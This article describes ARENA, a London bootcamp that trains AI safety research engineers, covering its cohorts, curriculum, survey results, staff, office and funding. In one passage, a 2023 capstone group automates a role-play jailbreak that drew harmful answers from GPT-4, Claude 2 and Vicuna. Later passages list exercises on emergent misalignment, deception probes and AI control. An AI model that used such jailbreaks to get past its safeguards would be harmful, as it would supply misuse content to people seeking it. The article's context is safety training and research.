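# ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator: its founder, directors, curriculum and results

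## How Callum McDougall founded ARENA, and its first two cohorts (2022 to 2023)

ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, is a training programme in London for people who want to work on making advanced AI safe. Callum McDougall founded it in 2022. It takes people who can already program and know some university mathematics, and teaches them the machine learning engineering needed for safety research. Its stated mission is to give people the "ML engineering skills, community, and confidence" to contribute to the field. In 2026, ARENA reported that the taught course lasts five weeks.

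Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to do what the people who build and use them intend. A research engineer writes and runs the code for experiments. In alignment, that mostly means training neural networks or analysing their internals. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a network's behaviour by its internal computations. Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding the outcomes of its actions. An LLM evaluation tests what a large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots) can do or tends to do, especially where that might be dangerous. ARENA's first two cohorts had no chapter on evaluations.

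### From MLAB to the first cohort

Kathryn O'Rourke and McDougall wrote in *ARENA 2.0* (2023), their impact report on the second cohort, that hands-on engineering experience is a "massive bottleneck" for anyone starting a career in AI safety. Participants told them that their undergraduate courses had not covered the transformer, the network design behind nearly all large language models. People could study alone, but they often found it hard. As bootcamp organisers, O'Rourke and McDougall may have been biased, but application numbers from a similar bootcamp in Cambridge also suggest a shortage of training. It drew 125 applicants for 20 places in one early round, according to *Apply to the Cambridge ML for Alignment Bootcamp (CaMLAB)*.

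McDougall was working on the shortage of alignment engineers before ARENA existed. In April 2022 he posted Cambridge Effective Altruism CIC's *Skilling up in ML Engineering for Alignment*, a request for potential and established engineers to fill in a survey on how best to gain the skills. The post described two ways to get more engineers into alignment, recruiting people who already had the skills and training people who didn't, and focused on training.

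Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation in Berkeley, had already provided a model for such training with its Machine Learning for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB), held for three weeks that January. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood and Ned Ruggeri, co-founder of the coding school App Academy, designed the curriculum, according to *Apply to the ML for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB) in Berkeley*. *Apply to the second ML for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB 2) in Berkeley* (2022) reported that about two thirds of the first run's participants were students who could not yet take a job. McDougall attended the second run, from 15 August to 2 September 2022. Redwood later wrote that it had no plans for a third.

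MLAB led McDougall to quit his job and work on alignment full-time, although by his own account he was not yet good enough to apply for full-time posts. The alignment research he had done earlier had made little impression on him. Interpretability impressed him more, and he wrote that he chose it "instead of a finance career".

The first ARENA cohort seems to have followed within weeks. McDougall's list of posts on the Effective Altruism Forum has no launch announcement, and nothing at all between September 2022 and the call for the second cohort in April 2023. The best evidence for the date is *ARENA-work*, a folder where Cody Rushing kept the exercises from what Rushing labelled the "2022 Virtual ARENA program" and dated them October to December 2022. In late 2023 McDougall described the first iteration as about a year old, which is consistent with those dates.

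Rushing's notes also show roughly what the syllabus covered. In the first week, Rushing built image-recognition networks from scratch. Next, Rushing trained a small transformer to reverse a string of numbers, and produced an imitation of Shakespeare after about 25 minutes of training on free hardware. The following week, Rushing tried to rebuild GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, but the result was "rather broken". The course then covered optimisers and scaling laws (the regular way a model's performance improves with size and data), and by week six Rushing had reached reinforcement learning.

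Only five people took part full-time. McDougall wrote that all five had gone on to work he was excited about, and listed it:

- internships at CHAI, the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley
- research with Owain Evans, an alignment researcher, including some papers
- building a community around open-source interpretability tools
- an interpretability job at EleutherAI, a non-profit research group
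- places in MATS, a research mentorship programme in AI safety then named SERI MATS
- a work trial at Leap Labs, an interpretability start-up
- a grant for independent research on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows

Some of the five account for more than one item. The record is striking, but with so few people it is hard to tell how much of it is due to the course and how much to the selection of participants.

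Early in 2023 McDougall taught at the Boston Winter ML Bootcamp, a spin-off of MLAB. There he explained a study he had heard about in a talk at MLAB. The study, on indirect object identification, examined how GPT-2 predicts that a sentence about Mary and John, in which John hands over a drink, should end with "Mary". By April he was using a notebook of exercises on it as the sample material in his call for the second cohort. McDougall's *How ARENA course material gets made* (2024) also credits everyone who worked on the two MLABs, because most of ARENA's first chapter is based on their exercises.

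### ARENA 2.0

Open Philanthropy, which had earlier supported ARENA with $18,800, recommended $223,569 for the second cohort to Conjecture, an AI company that was to host the programme. ARENA 2.0 ran for six weeks, from 22 May to 30 June 2023, in a London office it shared with MATS.

In its call for applicants, ARENA said it planned to take 15 to 25 participants and asked for about a year of university-level applied mathematics, strong programming skills and a concern for AI safety. Candidates filled in a form, took a coding test and had an online interview. ARENA expected to pay each participant $3,000 to $4,500 for the six weeks and to cover travel, lunch and dinner. On most days early in the program, participants worked in pairs on structured exercises from nine to five, with teaching assistants available to help. The later weeks left more time for their own projects.

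O'Rourke and McDougall set three goals: to teach the engineering, to move people into alignment careers, and to help them form their own views of the competing research agendas. They drew the curriculum from MLAB, from a deep learning course by the researcher Jacob Hilton, and from feedback on the first cohort. It had four taught chapters:

- **Prerequisites (5 days).** What neural networks are, and how training adjusts them: the program measures the error, works backwards through the network to find how much each weight contributed, and nudges the weights to shrink it.
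- **Transformers and mechanistic interpretability (8 days).** Participants built a transformer from scratch and then worked through a sample of interpretability research, much of it from open-source material by the researcher Neel Nanda.
- **Reinforcement learning (7 days).** The chapter started with methods that keep a table of how good each action is in each situation. It went on to deep Q-networks, where a neural network replaces the table, and to PPO, which adjusts the system's behaviour directly in small, cautious steps. It ended with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where people's judgements of a model's answers supply the reward.
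- **Training at scale (4 days).** How to spread the training of a large model over many processors.

Participants spent the remaining days on capstone projects. One group studied a maze-solving network to find where inside it "goal misgeneralization" arises, in which a system learns a goal that matches the intended one in training but differs from it in other situations. Another traced how information moves through a language model as it processes a long prompt. A third automated a method of bypassing chatbots' safeguards by getting the model to play a character. The group tested the attack across 43 categories of misuse and got harmful answers from GPT-4, Claude 2 and Vicuna 33B. Several participants kept working on their projects long after the course ended.

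Sixteen people answered the exit survey. O'Rourke and McDougall do not say how many attended, but if the cohort was within the planned range, between about two thirds and all of the participants responded. Participants liked the interpretability chapter best, giving it a median of 9 out of 10 for both challenge and structure. The median scores for structure were 6 for reinforcement learning and 5 for training at scale. The answers about careers were as follows:

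| Statement | Strongly agree | Agree | Neutral | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I have more valuable connections in the field | 13 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| I have gained practical skills for my ideal job | 14 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| I am more confident that I am a good fit for alignment | 5 | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| I have a clearer idea of independent research and feel better prepared for it | 9 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| I know more about the subjects that were holding back my career plans | 8 | 4 | 3 | 1 |

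Participants left more confident about their skills and contacts than about their fit for the field, which seems plausible after six weeks. This may not be a bad result if the course helps someone find out early that the work does not suit them. However, participants reported these feelings to the people who ran the course, at the end of an intense six weeks. O'Rourke and McDougall wanted better measures, so they planned to grade future capstones on originality, depth and code quality, and to contact everyone again after about six months.

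Recruiters from OpenAI and Anthropic got in touch straight after the programme to ask about promising participants. By the September 2023 report, OpenAI had hired one participant for its "DC Evals" team ("DC" probably stands for dangerous capabilities), and another had reached the final rounds for a research engineering job at DeepMind. Several went on to a summer research fellowship in Cambridge. Many of the rest were undergraduates who would not be looking for work for another year or two, so the low number of jobs by then is weak evidence of how well the programme worked. More participants than the organisers expected left with an interest in AI governance, which was not an aim of the technical course.

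Because of the low scores, O'Rourke and McDougall dropped training at scale as a separate chapter and moved its essential parts elsewhere. Participants had complained that ready-made software libraries hid the details they needed to understand, so the organisers planned more exercises in building things from scratch.

They also conceded that interpretability had taken up too much of the course. McDougall had earlier pushed back on a similar criticism of the capstones. He wrote that the projects were meant to give people engineering practice in groups, and that the original idea had not been to steer them towards safety topics. He said participants drifted to interpretability because they spent their days around people who worked on it. That explanation sounds right, and it means the choice of office influenced what people studied.

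The programme had also been "quite expensive to run", and O'Rourke and McDougall thought they could keep most of its value on a much tighter budget. For the third cohort, in January 2024, ARENA cut the course to four weeks and moved to the offices of the London Initiative for Safe AI.

### The capabilities objection

When the report went up on the forum LessWrong, one reader skimmed it and wrote that ARENA seemed to have "successfully trained a cohort of potential capabilities researchers". Capabilities research makes AI systems more powerful rather than safer. Someone who can implement PPO and spread a training run over many processors is useful to any AI company, whether they work on capabilities or safety. If the danger comes from AI growing powerful faster than people learn to control it, a safety course that trains capabilities researchers could do more harm than good.

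The organisers had already considered a version of this. O'Rourke and McDougall said they held back new material on subjects such as evaluations and attacks on models partly because good public teaching material might help capabilities research.

McDougall called the objection valuable and apologised for not addressing it properly in the report. He first answered that ARENA had picked people who already knew the arguments about alignment, and had advertised where such people would see it. Participants shared an office, talks and discussion groups with alignment researchers. All of them chose capstones related to alignment, though this wasn't strictly required, and nearly half were still working on theirs. Their median estimate of how likely they were to pursue a career in technical AI safety was over 70%.

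The selection argument is the best of these. The survey figure is weaker, as McDougall more or less admitted, because people who have just spent six weeks among alignment researchers will tend to say they want to become one. Neither selection nor setting applies to people who learned from the material online. Nobody had interviewed these people, who by then included over 300 members of the course's Slack group and more than 2,800 visitors to the exercise site.

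Another commenter moved the argument from people's intentions to their options. Alignment jobs are fewer, less stable and worse paid, so a newly trained engineer may apply for capabilities jobs while wishing for something else. What people do in their first year, this commenter added, is a poor guide to where they will be in two or three. (The same person had met some ARENA participants and thought the programme chose well.)

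McDougall replied by pointing to what the five people from the first cohort had gone on to do. He also argued that courses like MLAB and ARENA, besides teaching skills that people can use anywhere, give them friends in the field and a reason to stay. He gave his own decision to quit his job after MLAB as an example. I find the second argument more persuasive, because the first cohort had finished only about a year earlier, well within the period the commenter had called uninformative.

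Someone who had taken ARENA 2.0 then joined the discussion and wrote that there was "a good chance" they would be working in capabilities within a year. They wanted to work in alignment and were applying to several labs, but funding was so scarce that they had gone unfunded or partly funded for months. If that continued, they would need a job, and they preferred capabilities work to quantitative trading. They did not blame ARENA. They thought that any course that produces competent technical researchers will produce people who can do capabilities work, and that McDougall had taken reasonable steps.

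This is only one person, but the case shows the commenter's mechanism affecting someone whom ARENA had selected and who still wanted to do safety research. A bootcamp that chooses its participants still has little control over how many safety jobs are available when they finish. O'Rourke and McDougall had described jobs at the top safety labs as rare and highly competitive, though they judged that there were enough to make the programme worthwhile.

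McDougall said he would change his mind if check-ins a year later, which would have been in late 2024, found a "nontrivial fraction" of the first two cohorts working in capabilities. He wanted it on record that he thought this very unlikely. He didn't say what fraction would count as nontrivial, and some participants would be hard to classify. For example, the participant whom OpenAI hired to test for dangerous abilities was doing safety work at a company that builds the most powerful models.

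No such check-in on the first two cohorts appears to have been published, nor do the results of the follow-up planned for six months after the course. In its September 2025 call for the seventh cohort, ARENA named some places where alumni had gone, including MATS, the evaluation groups Apollo Research and METR, and the UK government's AI Security Institute. But ARENA listed only successes and gave no numbers, so we can't tell from the list whether McDougall's prediction was right.

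## How the course material is written and how it has changed (2023 to 2026)

ARENA puts its exercises online for anyone to use, so they reach many more people than its cohorts do. McDougall wrote a large share of them, and in July 2024 he explained how he wrote them, using three sets of interpretability exercises as examples. One covers indirect object identification, the study about Mary and John that he had taught in Boston. Another covers superposition, where a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions, and sparse autoencoders, which are extra networks that researchers train to separate those concepts. The last covers function vectors, which are patterns of activity inside a model that represent a task, such as giving the opposite of a word. Adding one to a different run can make the model do that task.

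### From a notebook to an exercise

McDougall starts with code that already works, preferably in a notebook, a document that mixes code, results and text. He used a demonstration by Neel Nanda for indirect object identification and one from Anthropic for superposition. Function vectors took more work because the notebook he had showed only how to use a software library. He went through the paper section by section and asked some of its authors questions.

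Next he reproduces the result, borrowing code wherever he can. He writes notes between the blocks of code to explain to himself anything he doesn't understand. For each of the three sets, he did most of this in a single weekend when he did nothing else.

McDougall turns the notebook into exercises only after this. He asks what he needed to know to write each piece of code, and tries to make each exercise test one idea. Anthropic's notebook, for example, calculated "dimensionality" (roughly how much of a dimension each concept gets to itself) inside a plotting function. McDougall thought students should understand this calculation, so he took it out and made it an exercise. He is likely to add a hint wherever he got stuck himself. Each section has learning objectives, usually three to six. He likes each section to end with a plot or some output from a language model, which students find more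 satisfying than passing a test.

Working this way helps because the writer has just been in the student's position. But one person will make only some of the mistakes that students make, so the exercises also need testing on other people. O'Rourke and McDougall thought a lack of such testing largely explained the lower ratings for the later chapters in 2023.

McDougall also said a good set of exercises should cover an active area of research (he exempted chapters that only lay groundwork), teach both theory and coding, and need little computing power. He left out causal tracing, a way of locating where a model stores or processes information, because few people were still working on it, although it had been influential. He added that it involved carefully executing an exact algorithm, with few distinct ideas, which students wouldn't find very satisfying. The obvious model to practise on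 also had a very long write-up full of details specific to that model.

These criteria favour interpretability. O'Rourke and McDougall made a similar point in 2023, writing that the field gives quick feedback and needs little computing power or prior knowledge. They also thought it was popular with new researchers partly because programmes like ARENA had produced so much teaching material on it, which would mean that ARENA has helped create the demand for its own interpretability teaching.

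### An example: indirect object identification

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small, the smallest version of GPT-2, completes sentences like this one:

> When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to

To arrive at "Mary", the model can find the names, discard the one that appears twice, and output the one that is left.

GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads. A head looks back at earlier words and moves information from them to the current word. Each word has a "residual stream", a list of numbers that the heads read from and add to. After the last layer, the model converts the final word's residual stream into a score, or logit, for every possible next word. Higher scores mean higher probabilities. The logit difference is the score for the right name minus the score for the wrong one:

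logit difference = logit(Mary) − logit(John) = ln [P(Mary) / P(John)]

Anything that raises both scores equally cancels out, so the measure isolates the choice between the two names. Across 100,000 such sentences, Wang and colleagues found an average difference of 3.56. A difference of that size means the right name is about 35 times as likely as the wrong one. The model gave the right name the higher score 99.3% of the time.

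Path patching tests whether one part of the model affects another directly. It takes the output of a head on one sentence and inserts it into a run on another:

1. Run the model on the original sentence, and on a copy with three unrelated names, so that no name repeats and there is no right answer. Record what every head outputs.
2. Run the original again, holding every head at its recorded output except the one under study. Give that head its output from the copy.
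3. Record what now reaches the "receiver", the part of the model that the head might be influencing.
4. Run the original one last time with the recorded value at the receiver. Let everything after it run normally, and measure how far the logit difference falls.

Holding the other heads fixed blocks the indirect routes. If the logit difference falls a lot, the head's output to the receiver was helping the model predict Mary.

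The receiver can be one of the inputs to a later head, and there are many such combinations. Some versions became quite complicated as McDougall wrote code for them, so he made the simplest one the first exercise, in which students patch from a single component to the final residual stream. Only a rescaling and the conversion to logits come after that, so the last step is almost trivial. This lets students learn what patching is before they have to keep track of its effects on later layers.

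Using this simple patch, Wang and colleagues found that only a few heads, all in the last layers, had a large direct effect. Three of them, which the researchers called "name mover heads", attend mainly to "Mary" and copy the name to the output. Two others make the right answer less likely.

The harder patches show why the name movers attend to Mary and not to John. Patching from earlier heads into the part of the name movers that determines where they attend identified four heads that steer them away from the repeated name. Those four depend on heads that detect the repetition. The full circuit has 26 heads and on its own achieves 87% of the whole model's logit difference.

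That explanation is impressive but incomplete. When Wang and colleagues disabled all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because backup heads took over. They also searched for and found groups of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the whole model very differently. These failures are useful to teach because a student who stopped after the first patch might think that three heads produced the whole behavior.

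ARENA still used these exercises as its sample material in its 2026 call for the ninth cohort, and suggested that participants could use their capstones to apply the method to other circuits or to improve path patching. The exercises also aim to show people how to explore a transformer, and few alternatives would work better for that than a small model with a known answer, even if a 2022 study of a small, old model may no longer look like the frontier of research that McDougall wanted.

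### What the syllabus covers

The table compares the taught days in 2023 and 2026. It leaves out capstones.

| Subject | ARENA 2.0 (2023) | ARENA 8.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentals of neural networks | 5 | 5 (optional) |
| Transformers and interpretability | 8 | 5 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7 | 5 |
| Training at scale | 4 | none |
| LLM evaluations | none | 5 |

ARENA added a week on evaluations with the fourth cohort, in September 2024. It said evaluations had become crucial to AI safety and it knew of no high-quality teaching material on them. O'Rourke and McDougall had thought a year earlier that the subject would suit a coding bootcamp, but wanted to work with experts first. Chloe Li, who led the fourth cohort, and James Hindmarch were responsible for curriculum design.

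Participants start the week by working out which dangers to test for. They then use language models to generate multiple-choice questions, and run the test with Inspect, a software library from the UK's AI Security Institute. After that, they build agents (language models that can take actions with tools) and test what the agents can do.

Twelve of the 33 participants filled in a feedback form about the first version, and gave it 4.9 out of 7 for enjoyment and 5.0 for usefulness. The most common complaint was bugs in the code. ARENA concluded that it should spend less time on writing prompts by hand and more on agents and the software for running tests.

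The biggest expansion came in early 2026. McDougall, by then on Google DeepMind's interpretability team, wrote a new chapter on "alignment science", with five sets of exercises:

- **Emergent misalignment.** Training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in unrelated situations.
- **Science of misalignment.** How to investigate why a model did something that looks harmful.
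- **Interpreting reasoning models.** These models write out intermediate steps before they answer.
- **LLM psychology and thought anchors.** Thought anchors are the steps in a model's reasoning that most influence what follows.
- **Investigator agents.** AI agents that probe another model for bad behaviour.

McDougall's announcement, *New ARENA material*, also presented three new sets on interpretability. One covers linear probes, simple classifiers that try to detect something from a model's internal activity, such as whether a statement is true or the model is being deceptive. Another covers activation oracles, language models that answer questions about such activity in plain words. In the third, students build attribution graphs from scratch. These graphs show which internal features contributed to an output.

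Each of the eight sets takes one or two days, for a total of 8 to 16 days, while the compulsory taught part of ARENA lasts only 15 days. No cohort could complete both the new material and the old, and much of the new material probably matters more to people studying online.

Other people wrote the additions to the later weeks. David Quarel, who had already worked on many parts of the reinforcement learning chapter, added material on reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. This method uses an automatic check, such as whether the answer to a maths problem is correct, instead of people's judgements. Hindmarch added exercises on AI control, which aims to prevent a model from doing harm even if it is trying to.

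The syllabus has lost some topics too. ARENA's list for the eighth cohort included deep Q-networks and sparse autoencoders, but its list for the ninth includes neither. The lists aren't exhaustive, so the exercises may still be available as options.

McDougall has credited the MLAB authors and Nanda, as well as Li, who updated and extended the function vectors exercises. But he wrote all eight new sets himself while working full-time elsewhere. ARENA said it hoped to hire a full-time content developer in 2026, partly because material in this field can go out of date within months.

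### The online platform and other courses

Until 2026, each chapter's exercises were on a separate site, which ARENA had built with Streamlit, a tool for making web pages from Python code. After the seventh cohort, ARENA put everything on one new website. The old pages stay up so that links to them keep working, but ARENA no longer updates them. It plans to add user accounts and progress trackers to the new site for people who study alone or on other courses. ARENA also keeps exercises in a public code repository, with instructions for outsiders who want to submit changes.

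ARENA cited "increasing demand" for the material in 2026 but gave no number, so the latest public counts of online users are from 2023. Other programmes provide better evidence of demand. Nanda used the exercises to train 15 researchers at MATS, six of whom ranked ARENA among their three most helpful resources. ML4Good, another training programme, asked to use parts of the material in 2023. In Oxford, ARBOx teaches a compressed version in the two weeks between New Year and the start of term.

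The most detailed account comes from TARA, the Technical Alignment Research Accelerator, which taught ARENA's material with permission in Sydney and Melbourne from March to May 2025. It met on Saturdays for 14 weeks, for people who couldn't leave their jobs, studies or families. The organisers took 21 of 46 applicants, and 19 finished. The programme covered about one ARENA day a week, and at that pace the whole course would have taken 25 weeks. The organisers left out reinforcement learning to save time, and several participants said they missed it.

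TARA cost about 900 Australian dollars per participant, with free venues, volunteer organisers and one paid remote teaching assistant. This suggests that other groups can teach much of the material cheaply, without ARENA's staff or a residential programme.

It is harder to say how much the structure helped people finish. The 19 who finished estimated their chance of completing ARENA's curriculum alone at 41.8% on average, but they were guessing about a longer course than the one they took, and they had just completed a structured one. TARA also held a 150-dollar deposit from each participant and returned 165 dollars to those who finished, which must have helped. Even so, 19 out of 21 is a high completion rate for a course that takes every Saturday for three months.

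TARA's organisers recommended removing the least useful programming problems. One of the people behind ARBOx has accepted that a minority of ARENA's notebooks provide most of the value. But ARENA's recent changes have mostly added material.

### Criticism from the 2026 participants

The 26 participants in the eighth cohort, which finished in June 2026, liked the course but had some complaints. One asked whether ARENA should put less emphasis on interpretability because the industry's priorities were changing. However, the interpretability week was the most popular, with nine votes. Interpretability's share of the taught days has also fallen since 2023, from a third to a quarter.

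The amount of material in that week seems to be a bigger problem. Several participants found the pace too intense, and some said they and others had got only about halfway through. Some of the alignment science sets were also too long to finish comfortably in a day. ARENA said it was considering how to improve the week. However, alignment science is part of this same week in the plan for the ninth cohort, so the pace will probably get worse unless ARENA cuts something or makes more of the material optional.

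About ten participants criticised the morning lectures, mostly for feeling rushed, especially in reinforcement learning. A similar number praised them. Participants suggested longer lectures, or reading the material first and holding a question session later. ARENA planned bookable one-to-one sessions with teaching assistants and group drop-ins on the hardest days, which would help people who had fallen behind but would not change the lectures.

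Only one participant chose the evaluations week as their favourite. Participants found the exercises less polished than the earlier ones, and got less immediate feedback on whether they were on the right track. Some wanted to know what makes an evaluation good or bad, including how to choose baselines and judge statistical significance. Participants estimated that they could have learned the week's content on their own in 1.3 weeks, compared with 3.3 weeks for reinforcement learning, and ARENA acknowledged that this fitted the criticism. Several critics still wanted to keep the week.

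Some of this may be hard to fix with McDougall's method, because someone designing a new test has no original to compare it with, as they would when reproducing a plot of a known result. The case studies of existing evaluations that ARENA has added to the week could help, if they show why some tests turned out better than others.

Participants also asked for new subjects. Coding with AI agents was among the most frequent requests, along with red teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses), scalable oversight (supervising AI systems whose work is hard for people to check) and more on AI control. ARENA said it would weigh these against its existing commitments. Its call for the ninth cohort doesn't list coding with agents, and the outline of the first week still includes advice on "using GPT-3 and 4" to learn faster. Applications closed only about two weeks after the eighth cohort finished,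 so the call may not reflect ARENA's final decision.

ARENA's exercises teach by making participants write the code themselves, so someone who gave them to an agent might finish in minutes and learn very little. ARENA could keep agents out of the core exercises and teach their use in the capstone week, when participants have a project to finish and already know enough to notice the agent's mistakes.

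## Later directors, the London office and the funders (2023 to 2026)

McDougall handed ARENA to a new team in 2024, after its third cohort. He had run the second cohort with O'Rourke, and he seems to have led the third while also working as a teaching assistant throughout it. The fourth cohort was three times the size of the third. ARENA named James Fox as director and Chloe Li as programme lead. Li also designed the curriculum with James Hindmarch, and Gracie Green ran operations.

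| Cohort | Dates | Participants | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | October to December 2022 | 5 | Callum McDougall |
| 2.0 | 22 May to 30 June 2023 | at least 16 | McDougall and Kathryn O'Rourke |
| 3.0 | Early 2024 | 11 | McDougall (probably) |
| 4.0 | 2 September to 4 October 2024 | 33 | James Fox, director; Chloe Li, programme lead; Gracie Green, operations |
| 5.0 | 28 April to 30 May 2025 | 28 | James Hindmarch, programme lead; Joly Scriven, operations lead |
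| 6.0 | 1 September to 3 October 2025 | 27 | Hindmarch and Scriven |
| 7.0 | 5 January to 6 February 2026 | 29 | Hindmarch and Scriven |
| 8.0 | 25 May to 26 June 2026 | 26 | Hindmarch and Scriven |
| 9.0 | 5 October to 6 November 2026 | about 30 planned | Hindmarch (probably) |

The 2024 team lasted for one cohort. ARENA reported that by the fifth cohort, in April 2025, Hindmarch had become programme lead, Scriven had taken over operations, and Fox had moved to an advisory role. Fox was still an adviser in mid-2026. Li came back as a TA for the sixth cohort. Hindmarch and Scriven have now run at least four cohorts, compared with McDougall's three. The staff of the ninth cohort are less certain, but in its call for applicants ARENA asked people to send suggestions for the material to Hindmarch.

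McDougall says in his Effective Altruism Forum profile that he spent about six months on Anthropic's interpretability team, where he worked on some of its papers, and that he now does similar work at Google DeepMind. The profile still lists him as director of ARENA, but this may be out of date, since ARENA calls him its founder in recent posts.

He has stayed involved, though. He was a TA for every cohort from the fifth to the eighth and gave a talk in each one's interpretability week. He also wrote the alignment science chapter that ARENA added in early 2026. Although ARENA has replaced him as a manager and he has a full-time job elsewhere, it still relies on him for much of what it teaches.

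David Quarel has been head TA since at least the fifth cohort. ARENA wrote that he "resumed" the role then, so he had presumably held it before. Nicky Pochinkov taught in the fifth through eighth cohorts, and since the sixth has also managed the computers on which participants run their code. The other TAs have changed from cohort to cohort. Participants can call a TA over through Slack, and one person in the eighth cohort wrote that Pochinkov "always starts running" to answer a question.

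### Running the course day to day

Hindmarch and Scriven's main changes have been practical. Participants fill in a two-minute form at the end of each day, and ARENA feeds their answers about pair programming into an algorithm that tries to match people who work well together. Administration had caused frustration in the fourth cohort, so ARENA automated travel bookings and reimbursements. The capstone week now includes careers talks and conversations with former participants who work in AI safety, because people in the fourth cohort had found the end of the course abrupt.

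Housing has been harder to get right. Several people in the fourth cohort had maintenance problems or long journeys to the office, and some said this affected their learning. For the fifth, ARENA raised the housing budget, booked earlier and visited every property. It later announced that, to avoid dealing with individual landlords, it would put everyone from the seventh cohort onward in corporate-style accommodation within about 20 minutes of the office by public transport.

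The seventh cohort stayed in one block in Dalston, which cost slightly more than scattered flats, and participants liked being able to spend their evenings together. The eighth stayed in Canary Wharf, a 40-minute journey from the office, in rooms without air conditioning during a series of heatwaves. ARENA said that group accommodation in London is expensive and scarce in summer, and that it would now require air conditioning for summer cohorts. Participants still gave the programme's operations 9.4 out of 10.

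### The London Initiative for Safe AI

Every cohort since the third has met at the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), a shared office in Shoreditch. Fox, Brozowski and colleagues wrote in their introductory post that LISA opened in September 2023 to support individual researchers and small organisations. Residents get 24-hour access to desks, meeting rooms, lunch and dinner, help with visas and accommodation, and talks by visiting researchers. Long-term residents pay rates that depend on their circumstances.

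The founders wrote that they chose London because it was the only city outside the San Francisco Bay Area where all the major AI companies had offices, and because many capable people couldn't or wouldn't move to California for visa or family reasons. Another reason was that the British government had just set up its AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). These reasons apply about equally well to ARENA, which recruits from many countries and brings people over for only five weeks.

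LISA was also a response to the shortage of jobs that the ARENA 2.0 participant had described on LessWrong. Fox and colleagues wrote that many strong researchers struggled to find a safety job after finishing MATS or a relevant doctorate, and that people who worked alone were less productive. They hoped that an office full of potential collaborators would help, along with fellowships for people who had already shown they could do good research. The office may keep some people in the field while they look for a paid job, although it can't create many of those jobs itself.

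ARENA moved there from the office it had shared with MATS, probably both to save money, since the second cohort had been expensive, and to be near the other residents. LISA's early residents included Apollo Research, Leap Labs and BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety. LISA also housed an extension programme for MATS researchers, so ARENA's participants could still meet the kind of people who had influenced earlier participants' choice of capstones in 2023.

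McDougall sat on LISA's advisory board, which consisted of representatives of its member organisations and helped decide who could join. Fox was on LISA's founding team before directing ARENA. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, another board member, has spoken to every ARENA cohort from the fifth to the eighth. This much overlap is normal in a small field and probably made the move easier, but it also means that ARENA's praise of LISA comes partly from people who helped build it.

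### Whether ARENA is a separate organisation

LISA is a charity separate from ARENA. It is legally named Safe AI London Ltd and registered in January 2025, according to the Charity Commission's *Governance SAFE AI LONDON LTD*. The Commission's *Trustees SAFE AI LONDON LTD* lists six trustees in 2026, none of whom appears among ARENA's published staff. When LISA advertised for a chief executive in early 2025, it had five full-time staff and named ARENA as one of several programmes that used its office.

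ARENA's legal form is less clear. Its largest grants in 2023 went to other organisations, but since 2024 the funder's records have named ARENA as the recipient. This suggests that ARENA has become a separate organisation, though a funder can also list a project by name while another body holds the money. LISA was planning to offer this service, known as fiscal sponsorship, when it introduced itself.

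### What participants thought of LISA

ARENA asks every cohort how valuable it was to be at LISA. The average rating rose from 8.9 out of 10 in the fourth cohort to 9.6, 9.7 and 9.9 in the next three, then fell to 9.4 in the eighth. Nobody in the seventh cohort gave a rating below 9.

Participants mostly valued the people they met there. In the fourth cohort, the benefit they mentioned most was feeling part of the AI safety community in a way they hadn't before. Participants in the eighth cohort often mentioned meals, where they talked to people from other programmes and learned how the wider field worked. One participant in the seventh said they didn't think they would have succeeded remotely.

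These ratings are high enough to take seriously, but they don't separate LISA's effect from that of the rest of the course. Participants had no other office to compare it with, and someone who enjoyed five weeks with new friends and free food would probably rate most decent offices highly. The comments about chance conversations with researchers are better evidence, because an ordinary office would not have provided those.

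The lower score in 2026 fits complaints that LISA had become too full. It already held about 80 to 100 people during the fourth cohort. In the eighth, four participants said congestion had affected their concentration, mentioning noise, talks held next to the main working area and too little room to move between desks. Some also disliked the new turnstile and the delays in the app that opened the doors. Yet 21 of the 26 gave LISA a perfect score, so the other five averaged only about 7. ARENA attributed the disagreement to individual preferences. That may be partly right, since some people enjoyed the bustle, but quiet matters in a course where people spend most of the day writing difficult code.

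### The grants

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is ARENA's only publicly known major funder. Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, often pays the grants that Coefficient Giving recommends. The table matches each grant to the cohort it probably paid for, judging by the dates, and divides the grant by the cohort's size.

| Date | Amount | Probably paid for | Per participant |
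|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | $18,800 | unclear | |
| May 2023 | $369,734, in two grants | 2.0 | $14,800 to $23,100 |
| November 2023 (probably) | £100,000 ($127,350) | 3.0 | $11,600 |
| July 2024 | £245,895 ($318,272) | 4.0 | $9,600 |
| January 2025 | £845,790 ($1,037,061) | 5.0, 6.0 and 7.0 | $12,300 |

The May 2023 total combines the grant to Conjecture with the $146,165 that Good Ventures' *AI Safety Support* (2023) records for another organisation, AI Safety Support. The cohort's size is uncertain, so the range runs from 16 participants, the number who answered the exit survey, to 25, the most ARENA had planned for. Even the bottom of the range is higher than the later figures, which fits the organisers' view that the cohort was expensive. It ran for six weeks, and ARENA had planned to pay participants a stipend.

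The £100,000 grant appears to date from November 2023. Open Philanthropy described it only as following its February 2023 support, but on its page for the 2024 grant it referred to support from November 2023. The £245,895 grant followed in July 2024, according to Good Ventures' *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* (2024).

The last grant was by far the largest. Open Philanthropy first announced it as £817,200, and in May 2025 the amount rose to £845,790, the figure given in Good Ventures' *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* (2025). The published grants total about $1.87 million.

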